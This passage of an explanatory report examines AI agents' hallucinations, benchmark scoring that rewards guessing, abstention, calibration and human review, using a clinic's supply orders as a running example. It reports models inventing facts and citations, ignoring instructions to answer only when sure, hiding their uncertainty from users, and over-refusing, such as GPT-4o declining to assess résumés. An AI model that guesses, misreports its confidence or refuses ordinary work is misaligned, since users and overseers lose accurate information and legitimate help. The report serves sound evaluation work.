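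Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap worked better, with reductions of 7.4 to 22.5 points. Getting the actual price is still safer, because this hint replaces one assumption with another that may be just as wrong. The clinic would also need to know which shop its agent disfavours.

### Databases, price lists and calculators

If the wholesaler offers its price list as a database, the agent can look up a product code and get either the exact price or an empty result. An empty result makes it obvious that the record is missing, whereas a web search nearly always returns something, even if only loosely related to the question. The program around the model can also copy the price straight into the order form, so the model cannot change it.

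Lookups of this kind suit facts that are numerous, arbitrary and likely to change, such as prices or software versions. GPT-5.4 chose far fewer library versions with known flaws when Wang and colleagues put a list of the safest versions in the prompt. The researchers supplied that list, so an agent that has to find the right record itself may do worse. Lookups also suit national statistics, which models recall poorly for African countries.

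An agent that looks things up still has to choose the right record and understand its units. Suppose a clinic needs 40 boxes of 100 gloves and has a limit of 400 dollars. At 9.50 dollars a box, the order costs 380 dollars. If the agent instead picks the code for a box of 50 gloves at 5.20 dollars, the calculator correctly returns 208 dollars, but the clinic gets half the gloves it needs. The low total may even look like a bargain. The agent should therefore report the product code and the number of gloves per box along with the price.

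### Checking claims against documents

A second program can compare an agent's answer with the documents it cites. The checker that Fan and colleagues built first splits an answer into single claims. For each claim, a model writes search queries for up to five rounds, deciding after each round whether it has enough evidence. The program fetches the full text of selected web pages and PDFs, keeps up to about 1,500 words of the most relevant passages, and gives them to a model that judges the claim.

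To test the checker, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers about research, which took them about ten hours. Fan and colleagues then measured how often the students agreed with each other and how often three automatic checkers agreed with the students' joint verdicts:

| Comparison | Is the source real and correctly described? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
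| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| The new checker with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE, an older checker | 94.0% | 81.8% |

SAFE reads only the short extracts a search engine returns, so it can miss evidence deeper in a document. The new checker beat the OpenAI model on support by only about four claims, which could be chance, but it cost about a third as much to run.

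The new checker still disagreed with the students about whether a claim was supported in 12.1% of cases, which adds considerable uncertainty to the results with web search. The checker found that 29.5% of the claims in Claude Opus 4.5's research answers were unsupported. If it made errors at the same rate there, the true share could range from 17.4% (if all the errors were false alarms) to 41.6% (if all were missed unsupported claims). It is probably closer to the middle, since a checker is likely to make both kinds of error.

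Checking is easier when the documents are at hand. The clinic could give a checker one sentence from the agent's report and the supplier page it cites, and ask whether the page supports the sentence. This should catch an invented offer of free delivery, but it would not catch a delivery time copied correctly from an outdated page or reveal that the report left out a cheaper supplier.

### No credit for work with a material hallucination

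Small error rates add up over the claims in a document, as they do over the steps of a task. If 1% of claims are invented and the errors are independent, about one in three of a lawyer's 40-claim memos would contain at least one invented claim.

A test of legal agents applies this stricter standard. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, published the tasks in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) explains that each task gives the agent an instruction and a client's documents, and the agent must produce work for review. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, in which a panel of judges checks the work against a list of requirements. The score for a task is the share of judges who find that the work meets every requirement, or zero if the work contains a material hallucination.

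With a panel of three, for example, a contract review that completely satisfies two judges would score 0.67. If it also cites a clause that is not in the contract, and the clause matters to the advice, it would score 0.

The best models now rarely make such errors. GPT-6.2 Astra had about three material hallucinations per 100 tasks. This figure isn't comparable with the 30% from Fan and colleagues because it counts only material errors, and counts them per task rather than per claim. The legal agents also receive the client's documents at the start, so they have less need to search for the right source.

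An agent that rarely hallucinates can still do poor work. In the original version of the test, which had no penalty for hallucinations, Claude Fable 5 came first by meeting every requirement in just 14.2% of tasks, as Artificial Analysis reported at its launch. Legal work can fail in many other ways, for instance by leaving out a risk the client needed to know about.

Strict grading gives a review with one invented clause the same zero as a review with ten, so the grade does not show how much work a lawyer would need to do to fix either one. The grade also depends on which errors the judges consider material. In a report on glove suppliers, a wrong street number probably wouldn't count, but an invented safety certificate should, because the clinic may choose a supplier based on it.

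## Can a model tell when it does not know?

The clinic's agent may search for a wholesaler's delivery time and find nothing. It can then report that it doesn't know, which researchers call abstention, or write "next day" because many wholesalers deliver that fast. To choose well, a model needs a fairly accurate estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. It also needs an incentive to act on that estimate, but most tests reward guessing.

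### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Answering therefore gives a higher average score whenever *p* is above zero, even when the model is guessing a stranger's birthday, where *p* is 1/365.

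Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both answer 60 correctly, and on each of the other 40 their best guess has a one in four chance of being right. The first model guesses on those 40, gets about ten right and scores about 70. The second answers "I don't know" to all 40 and scores 60. A developer who looks only at the scores will prefer the first model, although it gave about 30 wrong answers.

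Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they checked give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may get a lower rating than a fair answer with some invented facts. Language models also grade several of the other tests, and they occasionally accept a wrong answer that sounds right, which rewards guessing even more.

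Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training preserves the guessing that pretraining makes likely, because developers want high scores on tests that reward it. Their argument is based on incentives, and they did not measure how much any test changed a model. It fits the finding that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy less well after reinforcement learning, though that could have other causes. They expect that adding a few hallucination tests would help little while the main tests still reward guessing.

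### What should a wrong answer cost?

Their proposal is to change the scoring of the main tests and to state the rule in each question. The model would read that it should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

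This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*, so to score highest, a model should answer when *p* is above *t* and abstain when it is below.

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2). One that is 70% sure loses 0.2 points on average (0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2), so it should abstain.

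The penalty reverses the ranking of the two models in the example:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 60 |

Some exams for people have also penalised wrong answers, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues point out that those exams give candidates the rule in advance, while most earlier tests of hallucination did not give it to the model. A cautious model does best with a high penalty and a bold one with a low penalty, so an unstated threshold favours whichever model happens to suit it. If the question states the threshold, one model can do best at every level by adjusting when it answers.

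Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for a general test to base the penalty on real harm, which varies with the task and the user. A clinic can set the penalty this way for its own orders. Suppose the agent saves 5 dollars of staff time when it fills in a glove size correctly by itself, and a wrong size costs 45 dollars to correct. The penalty is 9 times the gain, so the agent should fill in the size only if it is more than 90% sure. A much lower threshold makes sense for the wording of a delivery note, where a mistake costs almost nothing.

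Writing a threshold into the prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it. DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Kalai despite an instruction to answer only if it knew.

### How often do current models guess?

The most current public figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test with 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tool, so the test measures parametric knowledge. Another model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. The test then reports three figures:

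- accuracy, *a*: correct answers as a share of all questions
- net score: the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones
- hallucination rate, *h*: incorrect answers as a share of all questions that the model did not get right

The net score charges one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference, 12, is the percentage of questions it answered wrongly. It did not get 21% of the questions right, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions to which it gave a wrong answer, is 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are whole numbers, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

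Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4.2%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) places it among the models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2, at different levels of reasoning effort, has the three highest net scores. The third is 64, so Carbon's can't be higher. The net score is *a* − *h*(1 − *a*), where *a* is accuracy and *h* is the hallucination rate, so with *h* at 4.2%, Carbon's accuracy can be no more than about 66%.

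These limits are enough to estimate how often Carbon is wrong. For 1,000 questions, the results would be:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if its accuracy is 45% | 450 | 23 | 527 | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if its accuracy is 66% | 660 | 14 | 326 | 98% |

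Carbon therefore gives roughly five to nine times fewer wrong answers than Claude Fable 5.2, and also fewer right ones.

### Which measure matters for an agent?

The hallucination rate can be misleading on its own because its denominator, the number of questions a model does not answer correctly, shrinks as the model learns more. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all ones it now declines. Its accuracy would rise to 80% and its wrong answers would stay at 12%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% (12/21) to 60% (12/20), making it look worse even though it had become more useful. The questions that a knowledgeable model still gets wrong are also likely to be the hardest ones, so two models' rates describe different sets of questions.

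This quirk affects the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely read ranking that combines nine tests. The index gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With those weights, the extra right answers in the example would lower the test's contribution to Claude Fable 5.2's score from 10.04 to 10.00 points. Still, the index now counts hallucination, which is a step towards what Kalai and colleagues proposed.

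A model can also get a low rate by knowing little and declining nearly every question. The third-lowest rate in the current test, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. In Artificial Analysis' results from the test's first version, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate, 1%. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0. That score would have beaten all but three models when the test first appeared. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that the others were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, so their net scores were negative.

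Which model suits an agent better depends on what happens after the agent declines to answer. If it can search for the missing fact, declining adds one search, while a wrong answer may spoil an order. In the table, Carbon needs 236 to 437 more searches than Claude Fable 5.2 and gives 97 to 106 fewer wrong answers. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer costs more than about five searches, or little more than two if Carbon's accuracy is near the upper limit. A search costs a few cents and a wrong box of gloves costs dollars, so the clinic should prefer Carbon, provided that the search finds the fact. If the agent has no search tool and nobody to ask, Claude Fable 5.2's extra right answers matter more.

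Accuracy still matters for an agent that searches, because the model needs enough knowledge to choose the right search terms. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a programmer's question about "MCP" (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools). A model that misreads the acronym may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

A buyer can run the published part of the test on its own set-up. When version 1.1 came out, the scores of 86 models on the published and secret questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points. The scores will stay this close only until developers train on the published questions.

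### Confidence that separates right from wrong

An agent cannot work out from its score on a whole test which of its answers to doubt. The easiest way to find out is to ask the model to give a numerical confidence with each answer. The official instructions for HLE-Diamond, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, already require this, although Artificial Analysis reports only how many answers each model got right.

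Kalai and colleagues compare calibration to weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they predict a 70% chance of rain. But a forecaster who predicts the yearly average every day can also be calibrated, and that forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a particular day. An agent's confidence needs to match its accuracy on average and also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

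Two models can be equally accurate and perfectly calibrated, yet differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose each gets 80 of 100 answers right. The first states a confidence of 80% every time. The second states 95% for 80 of its answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% for the other 20, of which four are right. With a confidence threshold of 0.75 and a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the first model answers everything and scores 80 − 20 × 3 = 20. The second withholds the 20 doubtful answers and scores 76 − 4 × 3 = 64.

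A model's stated confidence is text it generates, so post-training influences it. If raters preferred answers that sounded certain, a model may write "95% sure" about a guess. The clinic can check by recording the stated confidence for each answer and counting how many answers are right. Out of 100 answers stated with 90% confidence, a calibrated model would usually get between 84 and 96 right. If only 70 are right, the clinic can treat "90%" as about 70% for questions of that kind.

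### Asking the same question again

Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, a strong sign that it was guessing. The chance of three randomly picked dates all matching is 1 in 365², or about 1 in 133,000.

Repeating a question works because random guesses vary between attempts, but it fails when something pushes every attempt towards the same wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten attempts, and at least five gave the same wrong number, so a majority vote could not have produced the right one. Asking other models would not have helped much either, since Kalai and colleagues report that Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made similar mistakes.

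Suppose the program around the clinic's agent accepts an answer only if five attempts agree. The chance that a wrong answer gets through depends on why the model gives it:

| Source of the wrong answer | How often the model gives its favourite answer | Chance that five attempts agree |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess among 365 dates | 0.3% | about 1 in 18 billion |
| Habit, such as writing "medium" for an unknown glove size | 80% | 33% |
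| False fact learned in training | 99% | 95% |

This habit is a problem because the agent gives the most common size in all five answers without any evidence about this clinic. A learned falsehood is even harder to catch. Tian and Rizoiu's models preferred their false capitals so consistently that repeating the question would have made the answers look reliable. The same is true of an outdated delivery time that many web pages repeat, and of a brand preference as strong as the one Chu and Hou found. Comparing repeated answers therefore catches many errors caused by missing data but few caused by bad data.

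Kalai and colleagues cite several studies that detect or reduce hallucinations by checking whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent. The clinic could ask which days a wholesaler delivers, then ask separately which days it does not. If the model invented the first answer, the second may contradict it. This check will probably miss errors that come from an old but complete set of delivery terms in the training data, because the model's answers will agree with each other.

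Asking a question five times costs about five times as much as asking it once, so it makes sense to repeat only the questions that affect an order. Checking the supplier's current page once may be cheaper, and it can correct an error the model learned in training, which repetition can't.

### Signals inside the model

A model's internal calculations contain information about its uncertainty that may not appear in its answer. As it writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. If a model filling in an order form gives "medium" a probability of 40% and "large" 35%, the finished form shows only "medium". A program with access to the probabilities could flag the field as uncertain.

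These probabilities apply to words rather than facts, so a model that knows the answer may still give "next day" and "within 24 hours" a low probability each because it could write either. Post-training can also distort the probabilities.

Researchers can train a small classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. To get training data, they ask the model questions with known answers and record its activations. Kalai and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which both the activations and the model's replies to plain questions about its answers helped predict whether those answers were true.

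Such a classifier can respond only to differences in the activations. If a model learned a false delivery time from many pages, in the same way as it learned true ones, the activations may not differ. The classifier may also do worse on subjects missing from its own training examples, so one trained on trivia would need to be tested on supplier terms. Like Karvonen and Marks's edits, it requires access to the model's internals.

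### Training models to decline

Developers can use the scoring rule with a penalty as a reward in reinforcement learning. A model then loses points for wrong guesses during training, so it scores better by abstaining on the kinds of questions it usually gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that several common post-training methods have reduced hallucinations, including repeating conspiracy theories and popular misconceptions.

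Teaching a model new facts at this stage can make it hallucinate more. In a 2024 study that Kalai and colleagues cite, further training on new information first lowered the rate of hallucination and later raised it, possibly because the model also learned from such examples to state things that its weights do not support. Fixed examples of "I don't know" have a similar problem, because a question that one model can't answer may be easy for another. A reward based on the model's own right and wrong answers avoids this problem.

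Google's models show how much the habit of guessing can change. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% on the first version of AA-Omniscience. It therefore answered about 40% of all questions wrongly, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) names lower hallucination as one of two reasons for the gains of another Google model, which also has a hallucination rate of 4%. The two versions of the test have different questions, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Better coverage is not enough to explain it either, since a model can learn many new facts and still guess about the rest. Google probably changed how its models learn to respond when they are unsure.

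Anthropic's models improved differently, mainly by knowing more rather than by declining more often. On the first version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, so it answered 24% of the questions wrongly and left 9% unanswered or only partly answered. On the new version, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 12% wrongly and also left 9% unanswered or only partly answered. The comparison is rough because the questions changed, but it probably understates the progress, since the new version left out easy questions and most models score lower on it.

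More knowledge and more abstention can both reduce the number of wrong answers. But if a clinic's wholesaler has only five web pages, a model with more general knowledge may still guess about that wholesaler, whereas one that has learned to abstain may at least leave the field empty.

### When declining goes too far

Gemini 4 Carbon declined or only partly answered between a third and just over half of the questions. Some of those refusals replaced wrong answers, and others probably withheld right ones. Voss cites a study by the firm First Page Sage in which AI platforms that declined more often also hallucinated less overall. Part of that link is automatic, because a system can't give a wrong answer to a question it declines. The finding therefore doesn't show that the cautious platforms declined the questions they would have answered wrongly.

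A very high threshold makes even a perfectly calibrated model withhold many correct answers. With *t* at 0.99, the model must decline to give answers it is 98% sure of. Over 50 such answers, it withholds 49 correct ones to avoid one mistake. That may be sensible for a drug dose, but an agent that applies the same threshold to stationery orders will leave that work to the staff.

Some refusals are premature, because thinking first often recovers a fact that a model has stored but can't recall at once. An agent should therefore think, and then search if it can, before saying it doesn't know. Refusals can also be unrelated to missing knowledge. For example, GPT-4o refused to evaluate many résumés that had a placeholder instead of a name.

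Abstaining also affects some users more than others. The models that Afolabi and colleagues tested had learned far fewer statistics about Nigeria than about Britain. If those models abstained whenever they were probably wrong, a clinic in Lagos would get fewer false figures than it does now, but far more refusals than a clinic in Leeds. This would be an improvement for the Lagos clinic only if the agent then looked up the official tables.

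### Stopping to ask

Often a missing detail is not on any website. Only the clinic's staff know which glove size they need, so the agent has to ask them or guess. It should ask if guessing would cost more on average than asking. If "medium" is right with a probability of 80% and a wrong size costs 45 dollars to exchange, guessing costs 0.2 × 45 = 9 dollars on average, so the agent should ask a question that takes 2 dollars of a receptionist's time. At a probability of 98%, guessing costs only 90 cents on average, and the agent should order without asking. An overconfident agent that puts the probability at 98% when it is really 80% will skip a question that it should have asked.

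There is little direct evidence on how often agents ask for clarification, and some of the main tests don't allow them to. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for such a request. Artificial Analysis runs two tests of office work, AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, in which the agent produces documents and spreadsheets from a set of files. Under the instructions for both, the agent can't interact with the user. It must make reasonable assumptions and record them in its closing summary, or abandon the task if something essential is missing.

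Tests that don't allow questions are easier to run and compare because nobody has to play the user. But an agent trained to do well under these rules gets practice in making assumptions rather than asking. Noting an assumption is also a weaker safeguard than asking a question, because the note helps the clinic only if someone reads it before the order goes out. If the agent submits the form before writing its summary, the clinic learns about the guess too late.

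Other tests of agents do penalise harmful actions, although doing nothing scores just as badly. In AutomationBench-AA, which simulates office software such as email and customer records, each task has objectives to complete and guardrails, which are conditions that the agent must not break. The score is the share of objectives completed, or zero if the agent breaks any guardrail. An agent that has not yet completed any objectives gets zero if it stops, so taking a risk cannot lower its score. If it has completed 60% of the objectives and one more action would complete the rest, that action improves its expected score only if the chance of breaking a guardrail is below 40%. The scoring can therefore reward risks that real users would be unlikely to accept, such as a 39% chance of deleting a clinic's patient records.

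The evidence from developers is mixed. The results for GPT-5 suggest that rewards can make an agent more likely to admit that it could not complete a task. But a newer model does not necessarily ask for more additional information. In OpenAI's health test, GPT-5.4 asked for less than GPT-5.2 did. An agent may also estimate its own uncertainty well but not tell the user, as some agents did in the study by Sun and colleagues.

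Agents can also ask too much. If the clinic's agent sends a separate message about every field, the receptionist may start approving its suggestions without reading them, or decide that ordering by hand is quicker. The agent could go through the order form at the start and send one message with all the questions that the policy and stock list don't answer. Some questions will come up only later, such as when the preferred supplier has run out of gloves. The agent needs permission to pause for those.

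The clinic can rely less on the model for this by listing the details that every order needs, such as glove size, quantity, price limit and delivery date. The program around the model could then block the order form until each detail has a source, such as a line in the stock list or a reply from the staff. It would reject a glove size of "medium" that had no source, however confident the model sounded.

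## What should people check, and does checking work?

A glove order can be bad even if every detail has a source, for example if the agent copied the price from last year's catalogue. The clinic could ask its receptionist to check every order before it goes out, but that takes time, and she will still miss some errors. How much she should check depends on how often the agent is wrong, how much its errors cost and how many of them she would catch.

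### Between advice and full automation

Engineers use the term levels of automation for the different ways of dividing work between people and machines. The clinic has four options between doing everything by hand and leaving everything to the agent:

| Arrangement | Example | Errors it tends to catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent suggests | It lists three suppliers, and the receptionist picks one and orders | Suggestions that conflict with what she knows, such as a firm that delivered late last month | Suppliers that are not on the list, and false facts she has no reason to doubt |
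| The agent drafts for approval | It fills in the form, and she submits it | Entries she can compare with a document, such as the price | Earlier decisions that the form doesn't show |
| The agent acts within limits | It places orders under 400 dollars that the clinic can cancel within a day | Orders that break a limit | Bad orders that stay within the limits |
| The agent acts, and staff audit a sample | It places all orders, and a colleague examines one in ten | Errors that recur | Single errors outside the sample |

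A receptionist who approves drafts can catch a false price by comparing the form with the supplier's page. If the form lists 9.50 dollars a box and the page lists 11.50, forty boxes will cost 460 dollars instead of 380, and the order will exceed the clinic's limit. A missing supplier is much harder to notice, because every entry on the form may still be correct. The receptionist would need a list of the suppliers that the agent rejected, with its reasons, and even that list would leave out any wholesaler that the search didn't find.

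Limits work regardless of what the model recalls, because the program around the model enforces them. But a limit of 400 dollars per order won't stop an agent that orders the same gloves three times because it wrongly treats the first two forms as failed, so the clinic also needs a weekly limit on total spending. The option to cancel helps only if someone notices the error in time, and a wrong glove size may go unnoticed until the boxes arrive.

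OpenAI normally runs its Codex and ChatGPT Work agents with an automatic review and a policy on when to ask for confirmation. It tested GPT-6 Astra on computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, and reports that the model avoided unintended consequences better with these safeguards than without them.

An audit can reveal patterns that nobody would see in a single order. If 28 of 30 orders went to the same national chain, and the wholesaler was cheaper for 12 of them, the agent probably has a preference that the clinic doesn't share. Similarly, someone who reads job rejections one at a time can't tell whether the same applicant would have succeeded under another name. Finding out requires a matched-pair test, which compares the results of applications that differ only in the name.

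The clinic can also use different arrangements within one task. The agent could search and compare offers freely, since a bad search does little harm, and then wait for approval before it submits the form.

### When is a review worth its cost?

Let *p* be the probability that an order contains a serious error, *H* the harm that the error would cause, *c* the share of such errors that the reviewer catches, and *k* the cost of one review. A review is worthwhile on average if

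*p* × *H* × *c* > *k*

Dividing both sides by *H* × *c* gives the break-even error rate, *k*/(*Hc*). If an error costs 500 dollars and a review costs 5 dollars of staff time, the rate depends on the reviewer as follows:

| Share of errors caught | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 60% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 5% |

Suppose the agent makes a serious error in 3% of orders. A reviewer who catches 60% of these errors saves the clinic an average of $9 per order (0.03 × 0.6 × $500), and the review costs $5. A reviewer who catches only 20% saves $3 per order, so the clinic would be better off without the review.

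The break-even error rate is much higher for small mistakes. If a wrong glove size costs 45 dollars to fix, even the reviewer who catches 60% of errors is worth 5 dollars only if the agent gets the size wrong more than 18.5% of the time.

Reviewers also stop some correct orders. If the receptionist rejects 2% of correct orders and each delay costs 50 dollars, a review costs about a dollar more on average. The break-even error rate for a reviewer who catches 60% of errors then rises from 1.7% to 2.0%.

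Because the rule uses averages, the clinic should be more cautious about errors that it could not accept even once, such as a delivery of unsafe gloves. It should also count harm to other people. A rejected applicant suffers most of the harm from a bad screening decision, and the clinic may never find out that the decision was bad.

The clinic probably doesn't know what share of errors its receptionist catches, but it can estimate it by planting some. It could mix 50 faulty drafts into her normal work over a few months and block them from going out. If she finds 30, the best estimate is 60%, although the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. That range puts the break-even rate between 1.4% and 2.2%.

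### How many errors do people catch?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Medical researchers have measured it by planting errors in a language model's advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half had access to advice without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had been offered.

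| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those, it ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, since 76.1% is roughly halfway between 90.5% and 62%.

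The physicians probably caught fewer than 60% of the errors. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises medical research, and the rest could not catch errors they never read. If those who did not consult it did as well as the group with error-free advice, those who did were right in only about half of the flawed cases.

The trial compared flawed advice with correct advice and had no group without advice. Part of the gap may therefore be because the group given flawed advice missed out on good advice in three cases. The results don't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone, but a doctor who relies on an agent still needs to know how much worse they will do when its answer is wrong.

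The planted errors were also far more common than the clinic would expect from its agent. A physician who finds a mistake in the first few cases may read the rest more carefully. A receptionist who has approved 80 correct orders in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully, so she may catch a smaller share of errors than the physicians did.

People without medical training may find it even harder to spot bad medical advice. Digital Health Insights describes an MIT Media Lab study in which participants read answers to common medical questions without knowing the source. The answers came from physicians or an AI model, and some of the AI answers contained errors or inappropriate advice. Participants found the AI answers more thorough and easier to understand than the physicians', and preferred them even when the AI was wrong. A receptionist who has never read a safety certificate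 is in much the same position when an agent gives her a well-written summary of one.

### How people approve an agent's actions

Physicians in a trial know their decisions are being studied, but coding agents provide evidence from ordinary work, because many of them ask the user for permission before they edit a file or run a command. According to figures Anthropic published in February 2026, new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newer users.

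Experienced users may therefore supervise differently rather than less, by watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This probably works well for software, where tests often fail soon after a mistake and the user can restore an old version of a file. It would work less well in the clinic, where an order for the wrong gloves produces no error message. The figures also don't show how many errors either group caught, because users can interrupt an agent for other reasons, such as adding a request.

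If an agent asks for approval too often, the receptionist may click "Yes" out of habit. The clinic could drop the requests for harmless steps and keep the one for the order.

### What improves checking?

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on a trial of a way to make physicians more careful at the right moments. 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a red, amber or green light for each piece of advice. Each rating was the average of ratings from three models from different families.

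The group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the gain could be small or large. The trial doesn't show whether the accuracy figure, the lights or the combination caused the gain.

The lights may work less well outside the trial. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. Models are more likely to share errors that come from training data, because they learn from much of the same public text. If hundreds of pages repeat an outdated delivery time, all three models may rate it as correct, and a green light would then make the receptionist less likely to check.

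Showing sources helps if the reviewer reads them. Most of the unsupported claims that Fan and colleagues found in answers written with web search cited a real source, so a working link is little evidence that the claim is supported. Reading sources is also slow, taking the two students who labelled claims for that study roughly five minutes per claim. The agent could save the receptionist most of this time by placing the relevant sentence from the supplier's page next to each entry on the form. A simple program can confirm that the sentence appears on the page, so she only has to judge whether it supports the entry.

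Reviewers can also make their own decision before seeing the machine's answer. In an experiment published in 2021, before today's language models, Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept a suggestion. Taken together, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so staff may try to get round this step if it is required for every order.

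At the clinic, the receptionist could write down the glove size and price she expects before opening the draft. If she writes "small" and the draft has "medium", she will look into it. This wouldn't help with a fact that neither she nor the agent knows. It is more useful for job applications, where a manager can rate a candidate before comparing the rating with the agent's.

### Reviewing fewer cases

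The clinic can also have the receptionist check only the orders that look riskiest. Suppose the agent places 1,000 orders, of which 20 contain a serious error. As before, an error costs 500 dollars, a review costs 5 dollars and the receptionist catches 60% of errors. Suppose 15 of the 20 errors are in the 200 orders that look riskiest, perhaps because they involve a new supplier or the agent reported low confidence.

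| Orders reviewed | Errors caught | Harm avoided | Cost of review | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 12 | $6,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| The riskiest 200 | 9 | $4,500 | $1,000 | $3,500 |
| The riskiest 200, with 80% of errors caught | 12 | $6,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

The other 800 orders contain only five errors, a rate of about 0.6%, well below the break-even rate of 1.7%. Reviewing them would cost $4,000 and save $1,500. The last row assumes that the receptionist is more attentive when she has fewer orders to check. If she catches 80% of errors instead of 60%, she finds as many in 200 orders as she would have found in all 1,000.

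All of this depends on choosing the right 200. Missing details and new suppliers are easy to flag, but an agent that learned a false delivery time will report it with high confidence, and the order will look safe. So the clinic should also audit a random sample of the orders that look safe. If a reviewer who catches 60% of errors examines 300 of these orders and finds no errors, the clinic can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.7% of the apparently safe orders contain a serious error, which is just enough to justify leaving the rest unchecked. A clinic that places ten orders a month would need two and a half years to collect 300, so it may do better to review every order until it has more experience with the agent.

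### Signed but not checked

Large organisations with several stages of approval have still published invented sources, as Deloitte did in its report for the Australian government. In 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a paper on the benefits of AI that an investigation found was full of AI hallucinations, according to *A report on the benefits of AI* (Moon, 2026). *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) also covers a warning from GPTZero, which makes tools for detecting AI-written text, that invented citations are becoming more common. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI hallucinations embarrassed governments.

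Courts provide the best count of such failures because judges record their findings. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually invented citations. It also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed.

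| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

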